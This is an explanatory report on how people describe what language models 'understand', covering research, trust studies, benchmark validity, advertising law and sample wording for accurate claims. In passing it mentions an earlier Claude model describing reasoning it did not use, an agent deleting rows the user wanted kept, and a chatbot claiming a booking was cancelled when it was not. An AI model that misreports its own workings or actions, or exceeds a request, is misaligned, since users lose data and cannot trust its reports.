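By 2020, when Bender and Koller made a similar complaint, researchers were using these words for whole models. The BERT paper, for example, says that its developers wanted "a model that understands sentence relationships". They trained it to predict whether one sentence had followed another in a text. If we describe the model by that task, its developers still have to show that it understands. Other papers wrote of "machine comprehension" and of models that "recall factual knowledge". Bender and Koller say that these are gross overclaims if the words have their human sense, and that researchers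 who mean something technical should define it.

They also blame this habit for some of the hype in the press. Google wrote in a blog post that examples from its evaluation showed BERT's "ability to understand the intent behind your search". This claim about communicative intent is much harder to support than a claim that the search results had improved. A business website, apparently relying on the post, then said that BERT helped Google to "better understand how human beings communicate".

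The names of tests can mislead in the same way. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, points out that researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When a program beats people on a reading test, a headline reads "Computers are getting better than humans at reading". Bender and Koller describe how BERT did surprisingly well on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Researchers then added examples that negated one part of the originals, so that particular words no longer gave away the answer, and BERT's score fell to the level of guessing.

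McDermott's complaint doesn't depend on how good a system is, so it still applies to current models, which do far better than BERT. Even if a model does understand language, a paper could say so without giving any evidence.

### Shanahan's advice

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan gives the best-known advice on describing language models in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He doesn't mind loose talk about machines, such as saying that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. Shanahan thinks it is harmless with a watch, because nobody takes it seriously enough to tell the watch to try harder.

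The distinction is harder to make with chatbots, because people do tell them to try harder, and sometimes it works. Shanahan mentions that models solve more reasoning problems when the prompt includes the words "think step by step".

Shanahan advises us to keep reminding ourselves how these systems work. If you ask a bare language model (one without the software that turns it into a chatbot) who first walked on the Moon, you are really asking which words are likely to come next in human writing. A model can predict that "Burundi" will follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan says this isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. A model can also predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", though the completed phrase doesn't state a fact. He accepts saying that a model "encodes" or "stores" knowledge, as an encyclopaedia does.

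The nursery rhyme shows that predicting words is different from knowing facts, but a system that learned to predict words may still know some facts. Othello-GPT learned only to predict moves, yet it developed a record of the board and used it. Shanahan replies to such arguments that a bare model can't check its words against anything outside itself, so none of its mechanisms can be sensitive to whether those words are true. That is a reasonable ground for not saying that the model has beliefs, since we expect beliefs to change with the evidence. It is a weaker ground for not saying that the model "understands", since a retired doctor with no access to patients or journals still understands preeclampsia.

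In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says he never held that chatbots are *just* next-word predictors, though many readers thought he did. He explains that when he wrote that models don't "really" have beliefs, he meant that it isn't always appropriate to use the word "belief" for them as we would for a person. He has fewer reservations about using it for a system that takes in images, fewer still for one that can fetch web pages or run code, and the fewest for one that controls a body. In 2022 he had advised as much caution about robots as about chatbots.

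Shanahan's test case is a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person can go and look, but a simple chatbot can't, and neither can a current agent without a camera. The agent can look for a file, though. If it searches a folder, doesn't find the file and changes its plan, then by his standard it is fairly natural to say that it believes the file is missing.

Others want to go much further than Shanahan. In a 2026 *First Monday* article, Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender suggest replacements for common phrases, some of which Glessmer (2026) lists in her reading notes. "Speech recognition" becomes "automatic transcription", "model mistakes" become "model errors", and "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". The last change is meant to show people as the ones acting. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* argues that treating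 a system as an agent hides the people who build and use it, which makes it harder to hold them accountable. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects even to the term "artificial intelligence", because it doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies.

"Automatic transcription" is a better name whatever one thinks about machine understanding, since it describes what the product does. But some of the replacements change the meaning. Saying that students used ChatGPT doesn't imply that it helped them. If an agent deletes half of a sales table when the user wanted smaller type, it is wrong to write that the user deleted the rows with an agent. "The agent deleted the rows" is accurate, and a writer who cares about accountability can add who built the agent and who gave it access to the file.

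### The doctor who avoids the word

Queloz and Beckmann think the concept of understanding is harder to get rid of than it looks. Their reintroduction argument is aimed at "deflationists", who want to describe models only in mathematical or statistical terms, and "indifferentists", who think it doesn't matter whether models understand as long as their outputs are good. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and gets an unexpected diagnosis.

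1. The doctor must decide how far to trust this diagnosis, so she needs a way to tell trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones.
2. A mathematical description of the model doesn't give her one. The model turns text into numbers, transforms them and returns probabilities, whether its diagnosis is right or ridiculous.
3. Calling it "pattern-matching" doesn't help either, unless she can separate patterns that follow the causes of the disease from patterns in how people write about it.
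4. Test scores are too coarse. Two models can both score 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, one of them mostly by using shortcuts. She could look only at cases similar to hers, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, and that is what she is trying to find out.
5. She therefore has to ask about the process behind the answer. Would the answer change if the causes were different? Would it survive irrelevant changes to the case? Does it fit what the model says about treatment?
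6. Philosophers have offered each of these as an account of what understanding is. The doctor has brought the concept back without using the word.

The argument works well against indifferentists, because the doctor can't wait and see whether the output was good. The fourth step is a little too strong, because she could check how the model did on earlier patients with similar symptoms whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. That would tell her something, though less in an unusual case.

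A deflationist could object that we trust many instruments without asking whether they understand anything. Doctors trust a laboratory test for protein in urine because it responds to the right thing in all sorts of patients, but nobody says that it understands kidneys. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that the doctor uses such a test to answer one question, fixed in advance, but wants the model to handle a case that nobody planned for. This seems right, but it means that we return to the concept of understanding only for machines we rely on in new and varied situations.

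Another objection is that the doctor may need the distinction but not the word. If a colleague understands a disease, we also expect her to explain her reasoning and do well on related questions. Queloz and Beckmann agree that models often don't meet these expectations, which is why they want to redesign the concept before applying it to models. But a patient who reads that the hospital's software "understands" preeclampsia will have the ordinary concept in mind. The argument is therefore a good reason for doctors and engineers to investigate understanding, but a much weaker reason for the hospital to use the word in a leaflet.

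The medical research that Queloz and Beckmann discuss also shows that a claim about understanding can pass McDermott's test. If we rename Claude's preeclampsia feature "G1073", the patient's symptoms still activate it, and suppressing it still changes the model's next question from one about eyesight to one about appetite. The finding doesn't depend on the English label, although researchers still need independent evidence that the label is right.

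### Judging models by human standards

People who are careful not to exaggerate what models can do may underestimate them instead. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) describe two forms of "anthropocentric bias", their term for holding models to human standards without a good reason.

The first, auxiliary oversight, is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. In one study, people matched subjects with verbs better than language models did in sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

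Too little computation can have the same effect. One experimental model had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who was putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ "were too big". At first it rated "jars" more likely, but after more rounds of internal processing it rated "glow sticks" more likely.

It isn't always clear what counts as part of the ability. Models have matched or beaten people on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", where the answer is MNQ. They did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this to show that the models couldn't reason by analogy, while others replied that the shuffled version requires counting, which the models did badly without a tool. But people also have to keep track of how many letters to move, as Millière and Rathkopf acknowledge, so one could say that counting is part of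 the puzzle. A defender could explain away any failure in this way unless the explanation is tested, and the natural test is to give the model a tool for counting and see whether the failure disappears.

The other form is mechanistic chauvinism, which is dismissing a model's success because the model doesn't work the way a person would. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method. They think human abilities are a good place to start looking but shouldn't be a requirement, even if people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. This is clearly right for the doctor, who needs a method that works. It is less clearly right for someone who wants to know whether a model means by "pain" what a person means, because that question may be about how similar the model is to people.

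The phrase "it only predicts the next word" can also mislead, because it can lead readers into the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) accepts that the phrase correctly describes the main training task, but recommends that any description of what a system can do also state its tools and settings. He thinks "no understanding at all" is as unhelpful as "thinks like a human", and that it is better to say which tasks a system performs reliably.

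The phrase can also make a system sound safer than it is. Some of the words an agent predicts are commands, and the software around the model carries them out. Someone may give an agent access to their files because predicting words sounds harmless.

### How often writers use mental words

Estimates of how common this language is vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune searched news writing for "AI" and "ChatGPT" paired with verbs such as "knows", "learns", "needs" and "understands". Mackiewicz told News From The States that the pairs were less frequent than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested. Some of the pairs also only appear to attribute a mind to AI. "AI needs a lot of electricity" describes a physical requirement, just as "the car needs petrol" does.

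Another analysis of news coverage, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, found that 45.5% of articles about language models presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% did so in openly mental terms. A sentence like "ChatGPT wrote the letter" would presumably count as presenting it as an agent, but not in openly mental terms.

For research papers, there is an automatic measure called AnthroScore, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in 2024. It replaces the name of a system in a sentence with a blank and uses a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit there:

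A = log [P(human pronouns, such as "she") / P(non-human pronouns, such as "it")].

A score above zero means that the sentence reads more as if it were about a person. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) used a version of this score to count abstracts with at least one such sentence. Their share among abstracts that mention large language models rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. Because one sentence is enough for an abstract to count, the figure doesn't mean that half of this research treats models as people. The score also doesn't measure whether the description is false.

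Even ordinary words can count as anthropomorphic when people do the labelling. *Learn, Achieve, Predict, Propose, Forget, Suffer* (2025) found that "learn", "achieve", "predict" and "can" tended to occur in descriptions that people had labelled as anthropomorphic. By that standard, "it only predicts the next word" is also somewhat anthropomorphic.

### What the wording does to trust

Critics often assume that mental words make people trust AI more. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this with 954 people in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one with humanlike wording and one without. For each pair, participants read the humanlike description of one product and the other kind of description for the second, then chose which product they would be more likely to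 trust.

Overall, participants chose the product with the humanlike description in 51.0% of the choices about personal trust, which is too close to half to count as an effect. They chose it in 50.9% of the choices about which product would give its users better output.

The researchers used four kinds of humanlike wording, which described a product as thinking, acting, communicating or having biological parts. They ran the experiment twice and gave each type of product a different kind of wording the second time. The table shows how often people chose the humanlike description when asked about personal trust.

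| Products | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation systems and personal assistants | 56.5% (thinking) | 55.0% (acting) |
| Tutors and shopping assistants | 51.6% (communicating) | 49.8% (thinking) |
| Vehicles and drones | 47.3% (acting) | 49.2% (biological) |
| Legal and health advice | 47.6% (biological) | 51.1% (communicating) |

The type of product seems to affect trust more than the verb used to describe it. The first study suggested that words about thinking increase trust, but in the second study they did not do so for tutors and shopping assistants, while recommendation systems and personal assistants kept their advantage with different wording. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the researchers ran many comparisons. In their comments, participants mostly wrote about what could go wrong. One preferred the system that dealt with hobbies to the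 one that dealt with money.

The experiment could not detect whether humanlike wording makes people trust AI in general a little more. Everyone had to choose one product from each pair, and each pair contained one description of each kind. A general increase in trust would have benefited both products and left the choices the same.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving each person only one kind of text. Its 815 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Four groups read about either language models or recommendation systems, with or without humanlike wording. In the humanlike version, for example, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other version has "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth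 group read about catastrophic risks from AI.

Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that something has no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, seven measures favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one, about whether AI will match human teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect.

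The articles about catastrophe changed readers' minds. Their answers about whether AI is good for society were about 147,000 times more likely if their views had changed than if they hadn't. Readers also became less confident in safety testing. So a single session can change opinions, but an article's content mattered far more than whether it used humanlike words.

The experiment also bears on the worry about accountability. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by how responsible each was for a harm, and the combined results favoured no effect of wording on any of the three rankings. But even the catastrophe articles left the rankings of users and developers about the same. Those articles may not have dealt much with responsibility, or the rankings may be hard to shift, so the result on wording is less reassuring than it first appears.

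Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could build up over years of reading, and that their participants weren't typical of the population. The researchers also didn't ask whether the system understands anything, or whether people would rely on its answers. Readers could have come to believe that language models think without changing their views on jobs or safety.

The evidence that humanlike design affects trust is stronger than the evidence that humanlike description does. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving car more when it had humanlike features. In another study, how humanlike a robot seemed was among the strongest predictors of whether people trusted it and complied with it. A voice or a face is present throughout an interaction, while a reader can easily miss a verb in an article.

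Conversation may have a similar effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. It suggests that knowing you are talking to a computer may not prevent this. If so, someone who uses a chatbot every day already has an impression of it, and a journalist's choice of verb may add little.

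The word's effect on trust may also depend on the kind of trust. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant with either one function or three. People who found the assistant more intelligent rated it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence. After controlling for perceived intelligence, the researchers found that people who thought the assistant more humanlike still rated it higher on benevolence, but not reliably on ability or integrity. These are correlations, since the experiment didn't vary how humanlike the assistant was. They suggest that people may think a humanlike assistant means well without thinking it is any better at its job.

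Neither experiment on descriptions measured whether people stop checking a system's work, which is what critics worry about most. Researchers could test this by giving people the same agent, telling half that it "understands your documents" and half that it "edits your documents", and counting how many in each group open the edited file before sending it to someone else.

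## Writing accurate public claims about what a model understands

If a company advertises that its agent "edits your documents", customers can check the claim by opening a document. The claim that it "understands your documents" is harder to check, because customers don't know what would count as a failure. Companies often claim that their products understand things, and the evidence they publish with these claims is usually about something else.

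### What companies offer as evidence

In November 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described Gemini 3 as "much better at figuring out the context and intent behind your request". Google had made a very similar claim about BERT and web searches six years earlier. The Gemini announcement included scores for science questions, mathematics, images and video, but none for working out what a user wants. The closest was a ranking from LMArena, a site where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Voters know what they wanted, so their votes partly reflect how well each model worked that out. But people also vote for replies that are well laid out or sound confident, and the ranking can't separate these reasons.

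Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 in the same month and reported that its testers, who were Anthropic staff, thought the model just "gets it". Readers can at least see that the claim rests on colleagues' impressions. People who use models all day notice things that tests miss, but these testers presumably knew which model they were using and wanted it to succeed.

In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking began showing users a plan before it finished its work, so that the result would be "more closely aligned with what you need". OpenAI gave no figures in that entry, but it explained that the improvement was supposed to come from users reading the plan and correcting it. If the results do fit better, that is partly because of the users' corrections, and the model may be no better at guessing what they want.

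An entry from June 2025 is more informative. OpenAI reported that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro to the earlier o3 in every category tested and rated it higher for following instructions, so readers learn who judged the model and what they compared it with. "Following instructions" is also a narrower claim than "understanding intent". In another test, OpenAI counted o3-pro as successful on a question only if it answered correctly in all four attempts. By this strict standard, a model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on each independent attempt would pass only about 41% of them (0.8⁴).

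Some statements about understanding describe a goal. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that models "need to understand human intentions and values" to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A journalist who shortened this to "OpenAI's models understand human intentions" would be reporting a goal as a result. The German news site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

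### How developers want models to describe themselves

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty, in the October version, includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

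The October version also covers guesses about what users want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite mistakes. A model can follow instructions only literally, which will fail in cases the user didn't foresee, or it can replace the user's judgement with its own when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI wants GPT to point out things the user may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. A chatbot that writes "I understand what you mean" and deletes half a table makes this mistake, because it presents its guess as the user's decision.

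Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should be open about how confident it is, never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and show reasoning that reflects the reasoning behind its answer. An earlier Claude model failed this last standard when it said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, which it had not done. A model can follow a rule about describing itself accurately only if it has some access to its own workings.

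OpenAI and Anthropic are both cautious about consciousness. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered* reports that OpenAI avoids a definite answer about whether ChatGPT is conscious and considers this the more responsible approach. Anthropic says in its constitution that it doesn't treat Claude's reports of being conscious as evidence of consciousness, because they may just come from the training data. The same reasoning applies to "I understand", which people often write in emails and a model could easily have learned to repeat.

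Researchers can test whether rules like these change what models write. Guo and Wolfe (2026), who work at OpenAI, released a set of tests that measure how well models follow the Model Spec. Similar tests could also measure how much users can infer from a model saying "I understand."

### What a benchmark's name promises

Many claims about understanding in announcements come from the name of a test. The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), released in 2018, has nine tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. Models passed its human baseline in just over a year, and researchers released a harder version called SuperGLUE.

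MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark from 2020, consists of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including anatomy, law and school mathematics. A lawyer with perfect English could fail the anatomy questions, so a low score doesn't necessarily show poor understanding of language, and a high score doesn't show that a model could make sense of a client's vague note. Because "understanding" is part of the benchmark's name, a company that reports its MMLU result can put the word next to a percentage without having to defend it.

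Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They separated what a benchmark is supposed to measure from the task it sets and the way it scores answers. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is a set of school word problems, and a model scores a point for each answer that exactly matches the correct one. A claim about reasoning can go wrong at any of these stages.

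| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with people | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% were of things that experts define differently or can't clearly define. "Understanding" would surely be one of these things. Bean and colleagues recommend that a benchmark's creators state their definition anyway and say what it excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer doesn't count as reasoning.

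A convenient choice of test questions can mislead. AIME is a mathematics competition in which contestants can't use calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score on AIME is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers. A company that tests an assistant only on requests its own staff wrote may have a similar problem, because staff know what the assistant can do and tend to phrase things clearly.

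When two experts assessed the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately. The review also covers only papers published up to 2024, so it leaves out the private tests that companies now run.

One check on a test is to see which other tests it agrees with. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains this with an old statistical model from the social sciences. In its simplest form, a model's score on test i is

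xᵢ = λᵢ f + eᵢ,

where f is the ability we want to measure, λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on it, and eᵢ is everything else that affects the score. Suppose two tests of understanding intent both have a λ of 0.8, with scores and ability on a standard scale and unrelated errors. Their scores should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They should also correlate less with tests of something different, such as arithmetic. If all the tests correlate equally well, they may only be measuring how large each model is and how much training it has had. A company that claims its model understands intent could publish these correlations, which would tell readers more than another high score.

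### Rules for journalists and advertisers

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, added guidance on AI in 2023. It tells journalists to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems and not to call them "he" or "she". It also warns against repeating companies' claims about their products without checking them. In 2022, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, published a checklist of 18 common faults in AI journalism, including presenting a tool as if it acted on its own.

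The advice on human characteristics is hard to apply to ordinary verbs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" makes the program sound like a speaker asserting something. Replacing "says" throughout an article would be tedious, and readers rarely seem to draw conclusions from such words. The Associated Press's advice to check what companies claim matters more. A reporter who writes "The company says its assistant understands users" attributes the human term to the company but still passes on an untested claim.

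US law requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they advertise it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, warned in a 2023 post that claims about an AI product can be deceptive if they lack scientific support or hold only for certain users or under certain conditions.

Two cases show how the FTC applies the rule. DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, its developers had trained it to classify academic writing, and independent tests on general text found it 53% accurate, barely better than chance. The 98% claim might have been defensible if Workado had said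 what kind of text it applied to.

Neither case depended on the word "understands", and it isn't clear how the FTC would treat it. A company could call "understands you" puffery, the legal term for praise so vague that no reasonable customer would take it as fact. That defence weakens as the claim gets more specific. "Understands your medical records" implies that the product will read them correctly, and a customer could reasonably rely on that.

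A company can also be responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Lin cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was separately responsible. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that writes "I understand, I've cancelled your booking" without cancelling it.

### What a full claim specifies

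None of these rules gives a complete list of what a claim about understanding should contain. The list in Quigley and Maynard's *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (2026) comes closest, though it was designed for researchers. The auditor must first choose an aspect of meaning: what a word is about in the world, which inferences it supports, or what role it plays in social practice. A system may do well on one and badly on another.

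The auditor then states the correct interpretation of each test item, I(σ), and a way to measure how far the system's own interpretation, g(σ), is from it:

ε(σ) = d(g(σ), I(σ)).

The auditor also lists the items, the situations in which the system will encounter them, the disturbances it should withstand and how much error is acceptable. Quigley and Maynard want auditors to justify that limit by the harm errors would do, and to set it before seeing the results.

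The framework's demonstration uses a small simulated agent that moves around a square field, ten units on each side. Each command combines a colour with a direction, so "RED WEST" means the point one unit west of the red landmark. The agent trained on six of the eight commands. It succeeds if it stops within half a unit of the right point.

| Question in the audit | Result for the agent |
|---|---|
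| Do the parts that produce the interpretation belong to the system, and did it learn them itself? | Yes |
| Does it interpret single words correctly? | The largest error for any of the six words was 0.098 |
| Does it interpret whole commands correctly? | Seven of eight, with an error of 0.580 on "RED WEST" |
| Does the mechanism under study contribute to success? | Yes: all seven successes disappeared when the researchers disabled it |
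| Did training keep the mechanism because of that contribution? | Unknown |
| How far can a small disturbance shift the interpretation? | By up to 0.840, though by only 0.095 on average in random directions |
| Does it handle commands it hasn't met before? | One of two |

"RED WEST" was one of the two commands missing from training. The agent interpreted both words well, and adding its interpretations together would have put it inside the target, but it failed to combine them. Its developers could not have learned this, or what to fix, from a single success rate.

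A company could truthfully advertise that this agent interprets every word to within a tenth of a unit, that it follows 87.5% of commands, or that it follows half of all new commands. Customers would get very different impressions of the agent depending on which figure they saw. The last figure comes from only two commands, which is a good reason to print the number of test items next to any percentage.

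It is easy to overlook which parts belong to the system. In another audit, of word2vec's word vectors, Quigley and Maynard supplied the rule that combined words into phrases, so they don't credit the system alone with the accuracy on phrases. If a company's staff tidy up users' requests before testing an assistant on them, the tidying is likewise part of the test, not the assistant.

Most companies could not provide all the evidence the framework requires. Disabling a mechanism shows what it does now, but finding out why training kept it may require retraining the system under different conditions. Neither of Quigley and Maynard's audits answered that question, and outsiders seldom have the training records of a commercial model. The answer matters to anyone who thinks, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, that an internal state is about something only if it has the right history, but a customer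 who wants a document edited doesn't need it.

An audit also can't show that the auditor chose a sensible standard. An auditor who sets easy targets will report small errors, but critics can at least see the targets and object to them.

### "Our assistant understands what you mean"

Before a company advertises its writing assistant with this sentence, it should answer five questions: which sense of "understands" it means, which system it tested, how it tested it, whom it compared the system with, and where the system fails. No law, style guide or developer's rule described above requires all five answers, so these questions and the rewritten claims below are recommendations.

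"What you mean" is about communicative intent, so the company is claiming that the assistant works out which edit a user wants, not that it has experiences or that its words refer to things.

The system is the whole product, including its tools and the way people use it. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than that group, a difference that could have been chance. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed the case separately before the AI combined their views, and the doctors were 82% to 85% accurate, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. "GPT-4 is good at diagnosis" and "GPT-4 helps doctors with diagnosis" therefore need separate evidence.

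For the test, the company could ask 400 users to write down what they want before they send a request. The assistant and a group of professional editors would each edit the users' drafts, and both may ask one question before they start. Judges who don't know who made each edit then compare it with the user's note. Users don't always know what they want until they see a draft, so the notes are an imperfect standard, but using them is better than asking users afterwards whether they felt understood. Here are some invented results.

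| | Assistant | Previous version | Professional editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right edit, all 400 requests | 82% | 72% | 91% |
| Right edit, 300 requests with one plausible reading | 91% | 80% | 96% |
| Right edit, 100 requests with several plausible readings | 55% | 48% | 76% |
| Asked a question about those 100 requests | 9% | 7% | 41% |

The third row matters most for this slogan. When a request has only one plausible reading, the words nearly settle what the user wants. "Understands what you mean" suggests that the assistant also handles ambiguous requests, but it gets those right only slightly more than half the time.

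A press release has room for the main result, the comparison and the most important weakness:

> Our writing assistant now makes the edit people want for 82% of requests, up from 72% for the previous version. Professional editors managed 91% in the same test. If your request could mean more than one thing, the assistant may make the wrong edit without asking you to clarify, so we recommend checking its edits before you send a document.

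If a marketing department refuses to print the last sentence, it could drop the claim about understanding and write "edits documents from requests in plain English", which needs much less support.

A system card, the technical document that developers publish with a model, should give other people enough detail to repeat the test:

> We tested version 4.2 with the document editor and file search switched on and no memory of earlier conversations. It made the edit described in the user's note for 328 of 400 English requests (82%, 95% confidence interval 78% to 86%). For 100 requests with several plausible readings, it was right 55 times and asked a question 9 times. In 20 of the 400, it deleted material that the user wanted to keep. We did not test other languages, spoken requests or longer conversations. These results are not evidence about conscious experience, and we did not study the mechanisms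 behind them.

The 20 deletions deserve their own sentence because some mistakes harm users much more than others. Quigley and Maynard mention the expected effort of repairing a misunderstanding as one way to measure its seriousness. By that measure, deleting a paragraph is worse than choosing the wrong font, though each counts as one error in the 82% figure.

A reporter should add who ran the test, and can leave out the verb "understands" without losing anything:

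> The assistant made the change users wanted in 82% of requests, according to a test the company designed and ran. Professional editors scored 91%. On vague requests, the assistant was right just over half the time, and it rarely asked users what they meant.

The model's own reply needs no percentages, since the user wants to know about one request. If someone uploads a letter to their landlord and asks the assistant to make it "less stiff", it could reply:

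> I took "less stiff" to mean shorter sentences and a friendlier opening. I left the paragraph about your deposit unchanged because its exact wording may matter. Is that the tone you wanted?

### "It has no idea what words mean"

People who make the dismissive claim need to answer the same five questions, but they are seldom asked to. If the claim means that a model can't handle the standing meanings of words, it is false of many current systems. Even GPT-4 judged sentence meanings much as people do. If it means that a text-only model has never tasted or touched what it describes, it is true, but that alone doesn't show that the model lacks the words' meanings. If it means that the model's words don't refer to anything, it is one side of a dispute among philosophers that no test has settled.

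Official documents make similar claims. Lin quotes the AI policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which state that such systems "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin would tie such rules to particular tasks. An editor worried about weak peer reviews, for example, could forbid reviewers to rely on AI and cite a test of AI-written reviews. A more creative model would not make that rule obsolete, because the editor could repeat the test.

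A critic should also be able to say what result would change their mind. Someone who calls every success "just statistics" is no longer making a claim about a particular model. McDermott wanted evidence from programmers who claimed that their programs understood, and it seems fair to ask the same of people who are certain that models don't.

A campaign group that wants schools to be careful with chatbots could replace the slogan with a specific failure in its press release:

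A chatbot can explain a rule correctly and then break it. In a study published in 2025, GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme and then offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out". Newer models may do better, but schools should test a chatbot on the work pupils will do with it as well as on definitions.

This is more useful to a head teacher than "it has no idea what words mean" because it suggests what to check. It also names the model, so readers are less likely to mistake a result about GPT-4o for a fact about every chatbot.

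In a system card, the same worry belongs under limitations:

> The model learned from text and images. It cannot taste, smell or touch, and its descriptions of flavors, scents and textures depend on what people have written. We have not measured how accurate these descriptions are. Developers who use the model to write recipes or describe perfumes should have people check the results.

A news report can include the strong claim as long as it attributes the claim to someone and separates it from what researchers have measured:

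> The linguist Emily Bender argues that a system trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. Other researchers disagree, and part of the dispute is over what "meaning" is. Chatbots can define most common words correctly. A 2025 study compared four models' ratings of words with people's ratings and found the weakest match on ratings about body movement.

Developers may be tempted to have a model deny all understanding because that sounds modest. But "I'm only a program and don't know what words mean" is also a confident claim about a disputed question, and it could lead a user to ignore a correct warning about a medicine. If a user asks whether the model knows what "bitter" means, it can describe what it is able to do and what it lacks:

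> I can tell you which foods people call bitter, how the word differs from "sour", and what someone means by "a bitter divorce". I have never tasted anything. People disagree about whether you can fully know what the word means without having tasted something bitter.
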